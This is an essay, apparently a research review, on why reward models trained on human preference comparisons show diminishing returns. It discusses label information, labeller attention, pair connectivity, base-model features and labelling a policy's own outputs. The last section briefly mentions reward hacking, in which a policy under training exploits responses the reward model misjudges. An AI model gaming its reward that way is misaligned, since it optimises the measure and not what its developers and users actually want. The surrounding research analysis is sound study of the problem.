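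Even 20,000 bits can be far more than it takes to adapt a pretrained model to a task. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measured this with short programs that adapt a model using a compressed prompt, compressed training examples or a small set of extra weights. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the three pretrained models they tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits, about as many as 22,000 comparisons carry, brought the largest of them, OLMo3-32B, to 72.2%.

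Improving the same model further, to 78.4%, took a program of about 1.2 million bits, so 275 times as many bits added only 6 points. The best results on instruction following took about 10 million bits, as much information as 50 million comparisons could carry.

A developer can't use these figures to decide how many labels to buy. A program's length doesn't count the data that researchers used to find it, and people who compare responses aren't trying to write an efficient program. But the figures do show that a model can improve greatly with the first few thousand bits and slowly after that, and the curves for human labels have the same shape.

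### Labels that carry less than they seem to

The calculation above treats every wrong label as an accident that is equally likely on every pair. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models labellers who pay more attention to some differences than to others. The log-odds that a labeller picks the first response are

log-odds = η + β × Δ

where Δ is how much better the first response is on careful reflection, β is the attention that the difference receives, and η is a bias unrelated to quality, such as a habit of picking the longer response. An even split between labellers can mean that Δ is close to zero, because the two responses are equally good. It can also mean that β is close to zero, because one response contains a serious error that nobody noticed.

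In both cases the labels look as random as possible, with an entropy of a full bit. When β is small and there is no bias, the information that a label carries about Δ, in natural units, is approximately

information = β² × variance of Δ / 8

so halving the attention leaves a quarter of the information. Xing also proves a lower bound on the number of labels needed to find out which response is better. If the difference has size δ and the developer accepts a probability of error of at most α,

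n ≥ 2(1 − 2α)² / (βδ × tanh(βδ/2))

With δ = 1 and α = 5%, the bound is 4 labels when β is 1 and 325 when β is 0.1. A selection rule that seeks out even splits can't avoid the need for more labels, because it doesn't make annotators look more closely. The Skywork experiments are consistent with this. Quick judgments added 0.4 points to the reward model's score, while judgments from people with instructions, search engines and AI assistants added 3.2.

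Uneven attention can also lead a reward model to the wrong ranking. Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C. Labellers pick A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time and B over C 88% of the time, because C's fault is obvious only beside B. The majority is right on every pair. But if each pair is compared equally often, B wins 64% of its comparisons and A wins 60%, so a Bradley-Terry model fitted to this data ranks B first. More labels of the same kind make that wrong ranking more certain.

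Xing looked for this problem in 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes on 74 pairs of language models. If a single score per model explained the votes, the log-odds around any closed loop of models would add up to zero, apart from chance. No set of scores could produce 4.2% of the pattern, compared with 2.5% expected from chance, and a difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. But pooling voters with different tastes could have the same effect, and the result weakened when ties counted as half a win.

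The best single score lost only 0.0034 bits per vote, and perhaps 0.0013 after allowing for chance. For whole models averaged over many prompts, the Bradley-Terry assumption therefore can't explain why extra votes add so little. The loss may be larger for individual responses, which this analysis doesn't cover.

A comparison also gives almost no information about how much better the preferred option is. Xing examined 31,854 choices by 25 people who picked which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Each choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference. Kaufmann and colleagues got little from response times with text, so recording them may not help there.

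Asking for scores instead of comparisons is another way to learn how much better one response is than another. Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026), in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, calculate that scoring eight solutions to a problem is about 24 times as efficient as comparing them in pairs. But if the labels are consistent, comparing every pair once gives the complete ranking with 28 comparisons, so using eight scores instead reduces the number of labels at most 3.5-fold when only the ranking is needed. Their scores also came from an AI judge, and people find it harder to score consistently than to compare.

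### Which responses the pairs connect

A reward model can also learn much more from one set of labels than from another of the same size, depending on which responses people compare. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) identifies two properties that matter, margin and connectivity. The margin of a pair is the difference between the two responses' true scores. A reward model still ranks the pair correctly if its error in estimating that difference is smaller than the margin. Connectivity measures how well the compared pairs determine the score differences that matter in the test. For a linear reward model, it is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix. This eigenvalue is close to zero if the compared responses hardly differ in some respect that the test depends on.

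For any threshold k, they prove that

accuracy ≥ share of test pairs with margin of at least k − C / (k² × connectivity)

where C shrinks as the number of labels grows, typically in proportion to one over its square root. To extend the same guarantee to pairs with half the margin, C has to be a quarter as large, which takes 16 times as many labels. The bound may be loose, but it suggests why progress slows. Early labels settle the clear-cut pairs, and the ones that remain are close.

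They also trained four reward models, one per dataset, using 10,000 pairs from each. Each model was a linear layer on a frozen Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They tested all four on the same UltraFeedback pairs, which a Skywork reward model had relabelled.

| Training pairs | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
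| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The choice of dataset made a difference of 8 points. Getting the same gain from more labels would take more than seven doublings at the rate of improvement Stiennon and colleagues found. The choice of pairs can't explain the whole difference, because UltraFeedback matched the test and the datasets also differ in who labelled them. Still, SHP beat the two datasets about chatbot safety and helpfulness even though its responses came from Reddit users, a result that fits its higher connectivity. A developer's next 10,000 comparisons may add much more than the usual curve suggests if they cover cases that the existing ones miss.

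### Picking out what the base model already represents

If the base model already represents what makes a response good, the reward model only has to learn from the comparisons which of its many features to use, so further labels add little. This explanation goes back to *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis. The hypothesis is that a language model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people.

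"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses, without any comparisons. People judged the model's responses to be as good as or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, 65% of the time, and those of GPT-4 43% of the time. Adding more examples without more varied prompts brought sharply diminishing returns.

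This is only weak evidence that 1,000 comparisons would be enough, because a written response carries far more information than a comparison. The 1,000 examples contained about 750,000 tokens, so even at one bit per token they carried as much information as 3.8 million comparisons at 0.197 bits each. They also weren't enough to make the model reliably safe. Thirteen of them dealt with unsafe requests, and the model responded safely to only 6 of 10 test prompts with malicious intent.

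A more direct test is to look for preferences inside a network before and after it has learned from people. Galatolo and Beloucif found that preference training hardly changed the accuracy of their probes. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) reports a similar result for a network that passes its input through the same layers several times. Probes of the base model identified the preferred response in HH-RLHF 55.5% of the time, compared with 56.5% and 57.0% for two versions with further training. Only the larger gain, 1.5 points, was distinguishable from zero. With a different protocol, a probe trained on 32,000 pairs reached about 61% on one of the further-trained versions. Galatolo and Beloucif got 57% to 62% on the same dataset with 500 labels, so 64 times as many labels may improve a linear probe very little, although the models and test conditions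 differ.

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compares what a model represents with what it answers. In six base models and their post-trained versions, linear probes could distinguish German texts written by a person from those written by an AI. The models' own answers did not distinguish them and often favored the wrong label, and post-training made the answers worse on average. When the question was whether a negated statement is true, probes were almost perfect in every model, and post-training corrected the poor answers that several base models gave. In both cases, post-training mostly changed how the model used information it already had.

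The same study shows that a small set of correct labels can select a feature already in the base model that works for one kind of text but misleads on another. Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled judgements about news texts to a model's fine-tuning data. The model's answers improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries but reversed on chat messages, where they followed the direction that a probe trained on news had found in the base model. These experiments used questions with right answers, so preferences may behave differently.

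If labels mainly select features, a developer should be able to get more out of a small set of labels without collecting new ones. Tao, Du and Li (2025), in *Limited Preference Data?*, tried this with 1,000 human comparisons. They trained a small network to compress and reconstruct the language model's internal representation of each response, then added slight random changes to the compressed version. They used the altered copies of preferred and rejected responses as new training pairs. In best-of-16 tests, reward models trained with these pairs did better than those trained with extra responses that language models had written and labelled.

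The altered copies contain no new information about what people like. If they improve the reward model, then its performance at 1,000 labels is limited by how well training uses the labels rather than by how much information they contain. The self-training results from He and colleagues support the same conclusion, since most of the gain came from labels that the model had given itself. But both methods might also work by reducing overfitting, which would help even if the network had to learn the features from scratch.

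The general hypothesis has drawn objections. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) accepts that much of what alignment changes is style but argues that reasoning ability is less superficial. Vergara-Browne and colleagues discuss earlier studies in which performance kept rising with more fine-tuning data, contrary to a simple reading of the hypothesis. They respond that the hypothesis has to specify a level of performance, because a little information can bring a pretrained model to a good level, while the best level may take much more.

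Their results also show that pretraining sets how much adaptation can achieve. With the 7-billion-parameter OLMo3, no program they found brought a randomly initialised network above 1.1% on GSM8K, while a program of about 5 million bits brought the pretrained network to 67.6%. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought almost no further gain, but the post-training data included GSM8K's training data, which could partly explain the change.

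### Disagreement and shared judgements

Disagreement between annotators makes each improvement look smaller than it is, but not by enough to explain the slow rise. The researchers in Stiennon and colleagues' study agreed with each other 73% of the time. If every comparison divided people in the same proportion, a rise of 1.1 points in agreement with single labels would correspond to a rise of only about 1.6 points in agreement with the majority.

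Errors in cheap labels can also make a large human-labelled dataset look more valuable than it is, if the training method handles those errors badly. Galatolo and Beloucif used DPO to train their smallest policy on labels from a probe trained on 500 labels. It lost 63% of comparisons to a policy trained on 50,000 human labels and won 17%. With label smoothing that set the target for the chosen response at 60% instead of 100%, it lost 33% and won 25%, and the rest were ties. Much of the original gap therefore came from DPO's sensitivity to wrong labels. The smallest model was prone to degenerate responses, so larger ones might benefit less from smoothing.

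A benchmark can also hide the value of human labels by testing mostly what people agree on. In an evaluation by Zhou and colleagues, crowd workers agreed with one another 82% of the time on a sample of 50 comparisons, and GPT-4 agreed with them 78% of the time. When an AI judge agrees with people almost as often as they agree with one another, human labels have little room to do better. An average score can also hide large gains on a small share of questions. If 5% of a benchmark's questions depend on an unusual preference and new labels raise accuracy on those by 20 points, the overall score rises by only one point. A reward model that learned what a minority likes could even lose points if the majority supplied the test labels.

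### Testing the explanations against each other

The explanations overlap, but some results fit one better than another.

| Result | Little information per label | Features already in the base model | Noise | Tests of shared judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains also slowed with Aouad and colleagues' noise-free labels | Fits | Fits | Conflicts | Conflicts |
| An assistant trained without human labels scored about as well as one trained with them | No prediction | Fits | Fits if the human labels were poor | Fits |
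| ICM, given no labels, failed to find a preference for poems that mention the sun | No prediction | Fits | No prediction | Fits |
| Careful checking helped the Skywork reward model more than quick verdicts did | Fits | No prediction | Fits | No prediction |
| Forum votes helped large models on objective tests but not on subjective ones | No prediction | Fits | Partly fits | Conflicts |

Noise and the choice of benchmark can't be the main cause of the diminishing returns, because returns also diminish when the labels are perfectly consistent and the model is tested against the labeller's own scores. They still matter for how large the gains look. The forum votes are some evidence against the idea that benchmarks hide what people contribute. If benchmarks did hide it, millions of human votes should have helped most on tests of taste, but those were the tests where they didn't help. This evidence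 isn't decisive, because forum users may have different tastes from chatbot users.

No result in the table conflicts with the explanation based on existing features, but this explanation is also the easiest to fit to any result, because any success with few labels can be credited to features the base model already had. A stricter version, in which labels only determine how existing activations are weighted, could be proved wrong. It predicts that training the last layer should work as well as training the whole network. The evidence is mixed. With 500 labels, training weights inside the network beat Galatolo and Beloucif's probe on Nectar but not on UltraFeedback. Laubrock found that, in two models, the weights responsible for the changed answers about authorship were in the early layers. Training therefore does more than change how the last layer is read, even when the model already had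 the information.

We think the two remaining explanations account for different parts of the curve. The model's existing features explain why accuracy is already well above chance after a few hundred labels. Accuracy then rises slowly because each further label adds less information, since the model can predict most of the easy verdicts and needs many labels to settle the close ones.

An experiment could better separate the effects of existing features and label information by training one network on two preferences with equally reliable labels. One would be a preference the network already represents but wouldn't predict without labels, such as liking poems about the sun. The other would depend on something its pretraining text never covered. If existing features matter more, accuracy should jump after a few dozen labels for the poems and rise slowly for the other preference. If the information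 in the labels matters more, accuracy should rise at much more similar rates for both.

### Minority and personal preferences

Comparisons should add more when a base model can't predict the preference, most obviously when that preference differs from the majority's. The PRISM results suggest that alignment may make such preferences harder to find in a model. But the number of labels needed depends on whether the base model has the relevant features. A preference for short answers or for poems about the sun should take few labels to learn, because the base model can already recognise both. The first few labels are therefore much more valuable than later ones.

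Labels from one person about their own taste also carry more information, because disagreement with other people no longer counts as noise. If someone's labels match their settled preference 90% of the time, each carries up to 0.53 bits, compared with 0.197 for the pooled labels. Telling apart 1,024 possible combinations of tastes takes 10 bits, which requires at least 19 labels from that person, or 51 at the pooled rate. Real tastes don't divide so neatly, so a developer would need more labels than this, but hundreds of thousands of labels from strangers can't replace the person's own.

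More labels may be necessary where the base model's features are weak. Galatolo and Beloucif predicted preferences with 65% to 69% accuracy in seven widely spoken languages, including Chinese, Russian and Japanese. Their probes for sentiment in African languages were more than 70% accurate for most languages and reached 84% for Mozambican Portuguese, but managed only 58% to 60% for Amharic, which they attribute to its different writing system. A few hundred labels can't pick out a feature that the network doesn't represent clearly, so more text in the language might help more than more comparisons.

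### Unwanted inherited values

Christian and colleagues' reward models kept traces of their base models' values after 100,000 general comparisons, probably because few of those comparisons concerned such values. If one in a thousand did, only about 100 were relevant. A developer who knows which value to change could write 100 comparisons about it directly. Their labels would also be more informative than usual, because the reward model would get many of them wrong.

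Such a correction may not extend to other kinds of text. Laubrock's 2,000 labels fixed the answers on some kinds of text and reversed them on another, so a correction that works on short questions about freedom and love might fail, or do harm, in long conversations. Researchers would have to test it on kinds of text that the new comparisons don't include. The developer also has to know about the unwanted value beforehand, and ordinary accuracy doesn't reveal it.

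### Errors of the current policy

A policy under training produces responses that earlier comparisons didn't cover, and reward hacking concentrates on the ones that the reward model misjudges. Labeling these new responses should help more than adding labels to old ones. Razin and colleagues' experiment supports this, although its labels came from a reward model rather than people.

The work of Pukdee and colleagues on best-of-N data helps to explain why. In the simplest case they analyse, each pair sets the best of N responses against another drawn independently from the same pool. With N = 2 and a large pool, the reward that the model learns is

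reward = log F + constant

where F is the share of the pool that the response beats. Suppose the pool came from weaker models, and two responses from the current policy would beat 99% and 98% of it. The gap in reward is log(0.99/0.98), or 0.01, and the model gives the better response a 50.3% chance of winning. In a pool of the policy's own responses, the same two might beat 90% and 30%. The gap is then 1.1, and the chance is 75%. To teach a reward model the difference between two responses, a developer therefore needs a pool with many others that fall between them in quality.

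These labels go out of date as the policy changes, so a developer has to keep collecting them. They may also be harder to get right, because as policies improve, their remaining errors become less obvious and people who judge quickly are more likely to miss them. A few careful checks on the current policy's responses could then be more useful than many quick judgments, even if each check takes an hour.
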